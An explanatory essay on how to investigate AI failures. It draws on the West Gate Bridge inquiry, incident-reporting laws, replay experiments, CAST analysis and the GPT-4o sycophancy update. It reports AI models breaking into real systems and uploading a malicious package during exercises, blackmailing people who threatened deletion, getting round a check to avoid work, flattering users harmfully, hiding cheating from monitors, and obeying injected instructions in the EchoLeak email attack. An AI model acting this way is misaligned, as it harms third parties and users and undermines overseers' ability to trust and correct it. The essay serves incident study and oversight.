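Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026 when the European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. High-risk requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems for sensitive uses that are already on the market by the December date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

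Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed rules. According to a legal briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules the EU did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, so Article 73 may technically be in force already. But its duty probably has little practical effect yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that a separate duty, in Article 55, covers the most powerful general-purpose models.

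A general-purpose chatbot that gives voters the wrong deadline is unlikely to count as a high-risk system. The bank's assistant that empties the wrong account would probably fall outside Article 73 too. A&O Shearman's lawyers explain that, for AI in financial services, the draft guidance adds a reporting duty only for incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory lending. The bank might still have to report the event under separate EU rules on financial firms' computer systems.

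California's law is narrower in a different way. It applies to frontier models, general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four types of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute limits to certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage
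- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The wording leaves some large gaps. If nobody was hurt, the first clause would not cover the theft of a model's weights, and the third would not cover a model that escaped control and destroyed property. A company that builds a product on another firm's model has no duty to report unless it is also a frontier developer. New York's legislators had planned to tie reporting to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage, but adopted California's definition instead.

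The most important omission from all three laws is the near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The EU definition depends mainly on actual harm. In California and New York, only the clause on deception clearly covers an event that has harmed nobody. At West Gate, the 380 mm buckle on the east span was a near miss that exposed weak stiffeners and poor splices before the crew lifted the west span. Rules like these would not have required the designers to report it.

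### Studying one incident or many

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning from incidents. Single-incident analysis reconstructs one event and looks for its technical, organisational and contextual causes. Aggregate analysis compares many events to find recurring causes and trends, and perhaps to forecast future incidents, as researchers already do in aviation and epidemiology. Such comparisons require reports that describe events in the same terms.

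The five box girder failures between 1969 and 1973 show why it is useful both to investigate a single failure in depth and to look at several together. The West Gate inquiry could establish who had approved which calculation, but one collapse could not show how common such weaknesses were. The five together were much better evidence that the whole profession had a problem.

Public databases provide most of the material for comparing AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harm and "near harm", while the AIAAIC Repository covers events that have become public. Both therefore depend heavily on what people notice and choose to report. Companies' own monitoring has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They found no widely adopted system for collecting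 near misses in AI.

An incident database seldom records how often people use each system. A system with five incidents in 10,000 uses has half as many entries as one with ten incidents in a million uses, but its incident rate is fifty times as high. A short news report is also unlikely to reveal who approved a design or ignored a warning. Investigators need internal records to find that out, and companies must have preserved them.

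### An event or a subject

South Australia's Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence, under Iain Ross, Kate Pounder and Christopher Manning, is an inquiry into a subject rather than a particular failure. Its terms of reference cover productivity and economic growth, jobs and workplace practices, education, and laws for the safe development and use of AI, according to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026). The commissioners must also consider AI's effects on trust and democracy, and recommend reforms, focusing on practical action in the short to medium term.

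Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026) adds that the commission will look at AI in the public service and its use in simplifying regulation. Data centres are outside the scope, although an earlier outline from the South Australian Government included AI infrastructure and its demands for electricity and water. The state expects to spend up to A$3 million, and the final report is due by July 2027.

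Other engineers could check the West Gate commissioners' explanation of the collapse against the steel and the calculations. The South Australian commissioners have to weigh benefits against risks, and people who agree on the facts may still reject their advice because they value jobs, growth or privacy differently.

The methods differ as well. The South Australian Government plans public submissions, community forums, surveys and industry roundtables. These are good ways to learn what people want and fear, but a company is unlikely to disclose an embarrassing test result at a roundtable. To find such results, an inquiry needs to obtain documents and question the people who wrote them.

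An inquiry can be valuable before a disaster, when there is still time to prepare. InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026) reported that South Australia's Liberal leader said the state's AI Royal Commission looked like a "headline on the taxpayers dime". But because its terms extend to legislation, the commissioners could recommend a duty to report near misses, or a procedure for investigating serious AI failures.

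### When a public inquiry is worth its cost

On safety grounds alone, an inquiry is worth holding if p × D × V is greater than C, where p is the probability that its findings will prevent D deaths, V is the value placed on preventing one death, and C is the cost of the inquiry. If V is A$5 million and C is A$30 million, both chosen for illustration, p × D must exceed 6. A one-in-five chance of preventing more than 30 deaths would be enough.

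The formula does not include the number of people who died in the original failure. The death toll still matters as evidence of what could happen again, and because bereaved families and the public deserve an explanation even when the safety benefit is small. The probability p should include only what the inquiry would add to the work of the company, the police and existing regulators.

A full public inquiry makes most sense when a failure or near miss meets three conditions. First, the actual or potential harms must plausibly share a cause that investigators can trace. Second, that cause must threaten many other people, or the harm already done must be grave enough to warrant a public account. Third, existing bodies must be unable to find out what happened, perhaps because companies are withholding evidence or a regulator is itself under suspicion.

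If similar failures keep happening, a standing investigator is usually better than a royal commission, which has to recruit staff and learn the field from the beginning. A permanent body keeps its expertise and can look into smaller events before they become disasters. A database is the cheapest choice for frequent, minor failures, and the best one when the main uncertainty is how often failures happen.

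By this test, the standing investigator that examined the Tempe crash was the right body to do so. The deletion of Lemkin's database should be recorded in an incident database as a warning about agents with access to live records. The chatbots' wrong answers about elections should be addressed through repeated testing and published error rates. They would justify a public inquiry if evidence emerged that one chatbot had given many voters the same false instruction, and that its developer had known and would not explain why the chatbot kept giving it.

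## Tracing causes in a system without a fixed load path

Even when an AI failure deserves a public inquiry, the commissioners may not be able to find its cause. This objection to the comparison with West Gate has four steps:

- Engineers can calculate a structure's load path from its drawings.
- Investigators can therefore locate a structural failure in a particular member.
- An AI model has no load path.
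- An inquiry into an AI failure therefore cannot find the cause.

The claims about structures apply better to a finished bridge than to span 10-11. The claim about AI models is partly true, but the conclusion does not follow from it.

### The load path at West Gate

The drawings showed span 10-11 as its designers intended it, but it never reached that state. Its load path changed when the crew lifted each half-girder off its supports, when they placed the concrete blocks, and each time they removed a bolt from the splice. Buckling also changed it, because a buckled part loses stiffness and stiffer parts carry more of the load. When two strips of steel share a force F side by side, the first carries F × k₁/(k₁ + k₂), where k₁ and k₂ are their stiffnesses. Equally stiff strips carry half each. If one bows and loses half its stiffness, its share falls to a third and the other's rises to two-thirds,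 though the drawings still show the strips as identical.

To calculate the forces just before 11:50, an engineer would have needed to know which bolts were out, which had jammed and how far the plates had slid. No drawing showed any of this, so the engineer would have had to learn it from people who had been at the girder. The engineer could then have used mechanics to calculate the forces, though less reliably for thin plates than for thick ones.

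Survivors knew which splice the crew had been unbolting, so the commissioners could locate the failure without calculations, but its location explained little. By calculating how strong the half-girder needed to be and comparing that with the strength Freeman Fox had provided, they could connect mistakes in a London office with the steel in Melbourne. Investigators of AI failures have no formula for predicting how often a model with a given training history will empty the wrong bank account, so they have to connect training to behaviour by experiment.

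### A complete record without labelled parts

A language model's weights and input determine its whole computation, which consists of billions of simple operations such as multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone with the weights, the software, the input and the random numbers can in principle repeat a run and read every intermediate value, which is a fuller account than any engineer has had of the forces in a bridge.

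Causes are hard to trace in the network because its parts have no separate, known jobs. Engineers gave each splice in the West Gate Bridge a definite job, but training adjusts the network's weights together without assigning a purpose to any of them. The same weights may help to produce a refund, a poem and a line of computer code, while a single habit may depend on weights throughout the network. Two groups of weights may also each be able to produce the same output. An investigator who disables them one at a time will then see no change and may wrongly rule out both, just as the but-for test rules out both of two fires when either alone would have burned down the house.

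The causal path through an AI agent changes from one action to the next, because each action and its result become part of the next input. An agent that takes a thousand actions has used the same weights on a thousand different inputs.

Investigators can still find causes in such a system. Epidemiologists established in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, decades before biologists could describe the damage it does to particular genes. The West Gate commissioners could not raise span 10-11 again and repeat the morning of the collapse without the kentledge, but investigators with full access to an AI system can repeat its failure thousands of times, changing one condition after another.

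### Replay

If someone kept the necessary records, investigators can replay a failure by running the AI system again on the recorded inputs to see whether the failure recurs. A single replay proves little, because the system picks words at random.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In one incident, a research model attacked another company's system, then wrote in its reasoning that the company was real and out of bounds, and stopped. Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, letting it take up to ten further actions, and it backed off in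 only 5.5% of the replays. Anyone who read only the original log might therefore overestimate how reliably the model stops when it identifies a real victim.

If a run had the same independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, half the runs would stop within about 120 actions. If the chances were closely linked, some runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

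Rare failures take far more replays to reproduce. If a failure has probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, that chance reaches 95% at about 30,000 runs. By the same calculation, investigators who see no failure in 30,000 runs can be fairly sure that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000, but not that it is zero.

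It takes more runs still to show that a change made a difference. Suppose investigators suspect that one instruction doubled the failure rate, so that removing it would halve the rate from p₁ to p₂. By convention, they might accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that does not exist (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of runs they need, with the instruction and again without it, is roughly

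n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 1/10,000 and p₂ = 1/20,000, n is about 470,000. Investigators could expect about 47 failures with the instruction and 24 without it. In a much smaller sample, a real difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Runs per version to show that a change halved the rate |
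|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 55 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 430 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 470,000 |

A chatbot can answer a question in seconds, so a large developer could replay a short conversation half a million times. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. At 10 hours each, 470,000 runs would take more than 500 years of running time per version, although many could run at once.

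Investigators can save most of this effort by starting close to the failure. Suppose a conversation reaches a dangerous point once in 5,000 runs and goes wrong from there half the time, which gives an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If investigators start every replay at the dangerous point, 55 runs per version are enough to detect a change that halves the failure rate from there. But these replays cannot show how often ordinary use reaches that point, or whether the change would affect how often it does. Thousands of replays of one customer's conversation also reveal little about other customers.

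### Changing one factor at a time

Replay becomes an experiment when investigators change one factor and keep the rest constant. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found and attacked a real one with almost the same name. It downloaded users' records and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, it had called the company's website real, so a belief that the company was fictional did not explain the attack.

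Anthropic replayed the incident with different edits to the record. With no edits, the model used the real company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record for a business several years old only lowered this to 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading. With a firm prohibition in the instructions, the model left the site alone in every replay. Information about permission therefore affected the model's behavior much more than evidence that the company was real. The original instructions did not specify which systems were in bounds, so an inquiry could connect this result to an omission by the people who wrote the exercise.

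The timing of an instruction can matter as much as its content. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Investigators who checked only whether the instructions contained a warning would miss the effect of its timing.

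Small edits to a model's instructions can also undermine an alarming interpretation of its behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI behaviour, describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues on models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them. The instructions had told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that sentence cut the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. Anyone who had attributed the blackmail to a drive for self-preservation would have to explain why removing one sentence reduced it so much.

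Edits have side effects, however. When Anthropic added a statement to the research model's reasoning that the target was real, the model backed off in every replay, compared with 5.5% of replays without the statement. It also backed off in 14% of replays after a neutral addition, so interrupting the reasoning may have had some effect by itself. An edited record still contains the model's earlier harmful actions, which may make further ones more likely. Changing one factor at a time can also miss two factors that cause harm only in combination.

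Experiments of this kind are better at finding the conditions for an act than the motive behind it. According to The Decoder, a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An investigator has to rule out confusion before calling such an act deliberate. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests working out what each explanation predicts. In its example, a model called Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic error check to some software. Errors already in the software then blocked it from saving its work, and in 13% of runs it got round the block instead of fixing them. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It did not steer reviewers away from the evidence, which would have suggested that it was also trying to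 deceive them. But failing to find a cover-up is weak evidence against an intent to deceive, because the test itself may have confused the model.

The right remedy depends on why the model failed. A filter that blocks dangerous commands may be enough if the model misread its instructions, but a model that was trying to escape control would look for a way around the filter.

### Comparing versions

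If one version of a model fails and another does not, the cause is probably something the developer changed between them. Anthropic gave several models a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The difference between the older model and the newer ones is far too large to be luck. The exact rates are less informative, because another AI program was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models acted harmfully only when their reasoning correctly treated at least part of the setting as fake.

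Comparing successive models has the same weakness as comparing the east and west spans at West Gate. The models differ in many ways at once, so the results show that something in the development of Claude Mythos 5 mattered, but not what it was. A developer can make a cleaner comparison by copying one partly trained model and training the copies differently.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which turns the network's activity at one moment into a short English description. Claude Mythos 5 referred in writing to its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real.

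Before relying on the 44, an investigator would need to know how often the tool produces such descriptions by mistake. A false-alarm rate of one in ten would by itself account for about 23 of them. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent things, and treats the result as weak evidence that the model's written reasoning did not match its internal state. In a separate analysis of the research model, the tool repeatedly described the model as making excuses in 10 of 210 answers where the model carried on with its task. Anthropic found no reliable sign of this in answers where the model stopped. This comparison makes the finding more credible, though the effect was small.

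Interpretability is useful mainly because a model's own explanations may be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too much on those statements. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, they classed 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real for only about 1% of its actions.

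Questioning the model did not settle the matter. When asked whether its actions might do real harm, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question included a promise that nobody outside would read the reply. Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers more than it trusts the interpretability tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting the text.

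### Back to the training

Tracing an AI system's behaviour back to its training is the nearest equivalent to tracing a bridge collapse back to the design office. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest published case, a trivial one in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

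OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion whether or not the Nerdy instructions were present, so the habit had apparently spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it. Some of the models' answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, had also become training examples for later models. OpenAI had begun to train the next model before it found the cause.

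The evidence is consistent, but OpenAI did not report the stronger test of training otherwise identical models with and without the suspect reward. Anthropic ran an experiment of that sort on Claude Mythos 5. It started from a copy saved midway through reinforcement learning and gave it more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, such as by accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic then scored how far the model explained away inconvenient rules and evidence, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The average was about 2.8 for this version and 4.1 for the released model.

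The experiment shows that the extra exercises reduce the fault, but not what caused it. Anthropic searched the training records and found no definitive root cause, but it did identify a decision that probably made the fault worse. Before release, it had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with some early exercises of this kind and one without. It chose the version without them, which employees found much more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. The chosen version also had a penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the exercises.

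An inquiry needs permission to go back this far. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Redwood Research investigated under an agreement with OpenAI that limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The load path objection assumes that a cause must be a part that failed. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that explanations based on a chain of events work well when physical components fail, but that some accidents involve no such failure. She argued that investigators should also study the social and organisational structures around an accident. Leveson based CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) on this approach. Investigators who use it treat an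 accident as a failure of control and ask why the people, rules and devices that should have prevented it did not.

In 2006 a Comair airliner in Lexington, Kentucky, tried to take off from a runway that was too short for it, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The course slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* present an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot. No part of the aircraft had failed. The analysis starts with the physical event and works outwards from the people in direct control, adding others only where they help to explain a failure of control already found. For each person or organisation, it asks four questions:

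- What were they responsible for?
- What did they do, or fail to do, that was unsafe?
- What mistaken belief lay behind it?
- What circumstances made that belief seem reasonable?

The Comair pilots believed they were on runway 22 when they were on runway 26. Construction had changed the taxi route, but their chart did not show the change. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, which left it out of the crew's papers. The only air traffic controller, who was tired and doing two jobs, cleared the aircraft for take-off without checking where it was. Blaming the pilots alone, a mistake the slides call "root cause seduction", would have left the same hazards in place for the next crew.

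Investigators can apply CAST to AI without understanding the model's weights. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends a related method, STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), for finding hazards before an accident. STPA examines the system around a model, including its filters, monitors and human reviewers. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects in Google's own services. The study concluded that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

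CAST cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it does not measure how much each failure of control contributed. The MIT slides list poor management decisions, a weak safety culture and gaps in regulation as features of almost every accident, so finding them after an AI failure doesn't show that they caused it. To establish that, investigators need to compare the failure with similar projects that went well.

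### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement, ChatGPT replied with slogans in praise of hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

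OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software blogger, called this account "relatively thin". He compared OpenAI's second, more detailed account, published on 2 May, to a good report on a computer outage. That account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

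An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. Now suppose two separate changes each raise that share by 10 percentage points. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, by 7.1 to 6.9, so a team that tested each separately would have approved both. With both changes, ratings make up 40% of the total and the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

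OpenAI had also tested the update as a whole, and its standard tests generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with reactions to the old one. Those users seemed to like the update. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had just trained the model to attract, and a measure is poor at detecting a fault it shares with the training. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

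Applied to OpenAI's account, CAST produces a short analysis in which the beliefs are partly inferred.

| Task | Unsafe action | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the rewards | Weakened the signal that restrained flattery | Changes that help separately will help together |
| Testing the model | Ran no specific test for sycophancy | The existing tests covered what mattered |
| Approving the launch | Released the update despite testers' doubts | Users' approval outweighed those doubts |

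The table lists tasks because OpenAI did not identify the people who did them. It also did not say whether those people were short of time or exactly what the testers had told them. A commission would need to ask witnesses these questions.

OpenAI's "early assessment" of the training was that each change "may have played a part". A developer could test this by retraining the model with different combinations of the changes. Three changes would require eight training runs, and five would require 32. Replaying conversations with each version would take less computation than training it. Users noticed the flattery within days, so it was probably common enough for a few hundred test conversations per version to reveal a large difference.

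### What an inquiry could establish

Investigators could be very confident that the April update caused the increase in flattery, because the flattery appeared with the new version and OpenAI reported more balanced answers after restoring the old one. They could be as confident that OpenAI had no sycophancy test and overruled its testers to launch the update, since it has admitted both. They could be less confident that a sycophancy test would have prevented the release, because the people who overruled the testers might also have ignored a bad score.

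There is weaker evidence that the reward based on users' ratings contributed, though it plausibly did. Retraining the model without that reward could raise confidence in the finding from moderate to strong. Estimating how much the reward contributed might make little sense, because in a case like the invented example neither change affects the choice of answer without the other.

The least certain findings concern what happened inside the model. With current tools, an inquiry could not identify the weights responsible for the flattery nearly as confidently as the Commission identified a splice. Claims about a model's motives deserve similar caution, even when the model has written an explanation. An inquiry could still recommend a test for sycophancy and a rule for acting on testers' doubts, because neither requires knowing which weights were involved.

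## Evidence: wreckage, documents and logs

Replaying an AI failure or retraining a model depends on records that people kept before they knew investigators would need them. At West Gate, an official who was not part of the Royal Commission began securing the evidence within hours of the collapse.

### The coroner's committee

Victoria's State Coroner, Harry Pascoe, went to the scene at once. While rescuers were still searching the wreckage, he formed a technical committee of five people from engineering, metallurgy, building and chemistry. According to Public Record Office Victoria, its members had to preserve as much information as possible, record the facts on the site and keep an open mind about the cause. Two members inspected the site that evening and again the next morning. The following Saturday, the committee and the police interviewed one of the project's engineers at the site.

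The committee also gathered photographs, drawings and other documents. It then listed the ways the span might have collapsed and marked the ones that most needed investigation. A list like this helps stop investigators from settling too early on one explanation. That was a danger at West Gate, because survivors already knew that the crew had been removing bolts.

The companies laid off the workers within a few days, so potential witnesses soon scattered. Police took statements shortly after the accident, and many witnesses later read theirs out to the Commission. In their chapter for Sheldon and colleagues, Gregson and Humphrys call the committee's evidence and technical report vital to the Commission's work.

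After most AI failures, no official has a role like Pascoe's. The developer's staff usually secure the evidence, although their work may have caused the failure.

### Testing the steel

Rescue work took priority over preserving evidence. A newspaper report from October 1970, Papers Past's *Bridge area cleared after movement report*, describes workers using oxy-acetylene torches from dawn to free bodies trapped in the steel. Torch cutting melts the edges of a plate and can destroy signs of how a joint failed. The committee's visit on the first evening was valuable because its members could record parts of the wreckage before anyone cut them.

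Noel Murray, a professor of structural engineering at Monash University in Melbourne, was a member of the committee, according to Smith's encyclopedia entry *Murray, Noel William*. In a paper on thin plates with flat stiffeners, Murray distinguished two ways for such a panel to fail. The plate buckles if the panel bows so that the free edges of the stiffeners stretch, and the stiffeners buckle if it bows the other way, which compresses those edges. Steel that has bent far enough keeps its new shape, so a crumpled panel can show which of the two happened. But span 10-11 had also fallen 50 metres, so investigators had to work out which damage had caused the fall and which had resulted from it.

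Tests on surviving pieces could help with this. Murray and a colleague, Paul Grundy, visited the site the day after the collapse and later tested large pieces of the deck, according to Monash University's *The structures group*. They used the university's strong floor, a 39-by-13-metre slab to which engineers can anchor both a test piece and the machinery that loads it. Part of the work simulated conditions during construction, according to an article on the university's website, *Remembering the West Gate Bridge collapse 50 years on*. Murray also testified at length to the Commission.

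Neither of these Monash accounts gives the loads at which the pieces failed, so it is hard to judge how much the tests added to the Commission's calculations. Some of the tests may have been for the rebuilding instead, since Smith mentions full-scale tests alongside advice on the redesign. Six fragments of the span now stand in the gardens of Monash's Clayton campus, according to Australia's National Film and Sound Archive (NFSA, 2020).

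### Documents and dead witnesses

The commissioners needed documents to establish who had approved the erection method or ignored a warning, because the steel could not show this. In July 1970, for example, Maunsell's London office wrote to the Authority that John Holland's contract was in effect "a labour-supply contract" and that all important technical decisions now fell to the consulting engineers. But testimony showed that John Holland's staff often followed WSC's engineers instead, as Hindshaw, the consultants' resident engineer, had found.

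Questioning could also reveal why a document was written. After the Milford Haven collapse, Geoff Fernie, one of the consulting engineers in Melbourne, sent Freeman Fox a telex asking for alternatives to a proposal for stiffening the splices. He wrote that the proposal's implications would be "very severe on labour, authority". At the hearings he admitted that it would have been embarrassing to start strengthening the bridge after assuring the workers that it was safe.

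Charrett notes that Freeman Fox rarely answered the contractor's letters asking for technical information, and that its replies often left the information out. These gaps were some of the most telling evidence, but a missing reply is good evidence that a letter went unanswered only if the files are otherwise fairly complete. At West Gate the commissioners could compare the files of several companies, so a letter missing from one might turn up in another.

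Hindshaw and Tracy died in the collapse, as did Peter Crossley, a site engineer for Freeman Fox. The commissioners reconstructed their decisions from what the three had written and what survivors remembered them saying. Hindshaw had written to John Holland's engineers three times, asking them to make the men follow the agreed procedures, and had threatened to stop the work. The company's general manager, Trevor Nixon, replied as though he thought Hindshaw was exaggerating.

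Remembered remarks are weaker evidence. Max Adams, a boilermaker, testified that Tracy and Ward had each told him to "throw a bag" over the buckle so that the Authority's general manager would not see it, which Adams had taken as a joke. Ward could still explain the remark, but Tracy had died. Survivors may also have reasons to shift blame to the dead. The letters and diaries written before 15 October were more trustworthy, because their writers did not yet know what they would have to explain.

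Even a reliable document can support opposite conclusions. The commissioners printed a list of 21 industrial disputes from April to August 1970 as evidence that the unions had disrupted the work. Gregson and Humphrys concluded from the same list that most of the disputes were about health and safety. Their count may be too high, since it includes overtime disputes with some safety element, but they could make it only because the Commission had published the list.

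### The AI counterparts

An inquiry into an AI failure would need evidence of the same general kinds. The periods below are typical, and companies vary.

| AI evidence, with its West Gate counterpart | Who usually holds it | How long it lasts | How it can be lost or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version (the fallen steel) | Developer | Indefinitely, if someone saves a copy | An update replaces it, or the developer deletes it |
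| Deployer's instructions and settings (site instructions) | Deployer | Until the next edit, unless the deployer keeps old versions | Someone overwrites them |
| Conversation and tool logs (the positions of bolts and plates) | Developer, deployer and tool suppliers | Often weeks or months, sometimes no time at all | Software deletes them on schedule, or never records them |
| Training records (design calculations) | Developer | No usual period | Staff delete saved copies of the partly trained model |
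| Test results (checks of the design) | Developer and outside testers | As long as someone keeps the files | A company keeps only the favourable ones |
| Internal messages (letters, telexes and diaries) | Each company | From a day to many years | Chat software deletes them automatically |
| Staff testimony (sworn testimony) | Individual people | Years, with growing errors | Memories fade and people leave |

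Investigators can copy a model exactly, which gives it a great advantage over wreckage as evidence. Engineers who load a piece of bridge deck until it buckles cannot repeat the test on that piece. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Investigators with suitable computers can run the copy as often as they like.

The fallen span was much harder to hide, because it lay on a river bank in a large city and Pascoe's committee could inspect it without asking Freeman Fox. Most commercial AI models, by contrast, are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls or rents, and users see only the answers. The developer can change or withdraw a model without renaming the product. Users may notice that the answers are different, but they cannot tell whether the cause is the model, its instructions, a filter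 or chance.

A cryptographic hash can make tampering easier to detect. It is a short number calculated from a file, and altering even one of a model's weights would almost certainly change it. If a developer gave an inquiry the model's hash on the day of an incident, investigators could check months later that they had received the same file. The hash would not prove that the user had encountered this model, but investigators could test that by running the recorded inputs through it and comparing its answers with those in the log.

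Hashing can also protect the log. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, anyone who alters an old entry must also recalculate every later hash. An outside body that holds a recent hash would then discover the change. Hashing does not reveal events that the company never logged.

The model's written reasoning is the closest equivalent to Hindshaw's diary, since the model produces it before anyone knows how the task will end. But it may not match the computation that led to the action, and training can make it even less reliable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. A developer could therefore spoil this evidence long before an incident, without meaning to mislead an inquiry.

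### What an agent's records should contain

Ezell and colleagues connect possible causes of an agent's failure to the records that would test them. Their framework has three kinds of causal factor:

- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools.
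- **Contextual factors** are the conditions of a particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool that fails or a web page with false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes observable behaviour and does not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and when Copilot read it, Copilot could leak confidential data without the user doing anything. The scaffolding's failure to filter out the instructions or block the leak was a system factor, and the email in an inbox Copilot could read was a contextual factor.

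Copilot's cognitive error is uncertain. It may have mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's, or identified them correctly and obeyed them anyway. Public accounts of the flaw omit the details that could show which happened. Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate inputs, the outputs, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences. The repair depends on which error occurred, because marking outside text more clearly might help a model that confused the two sources but would do less for one that distinguished them and still obeyed.

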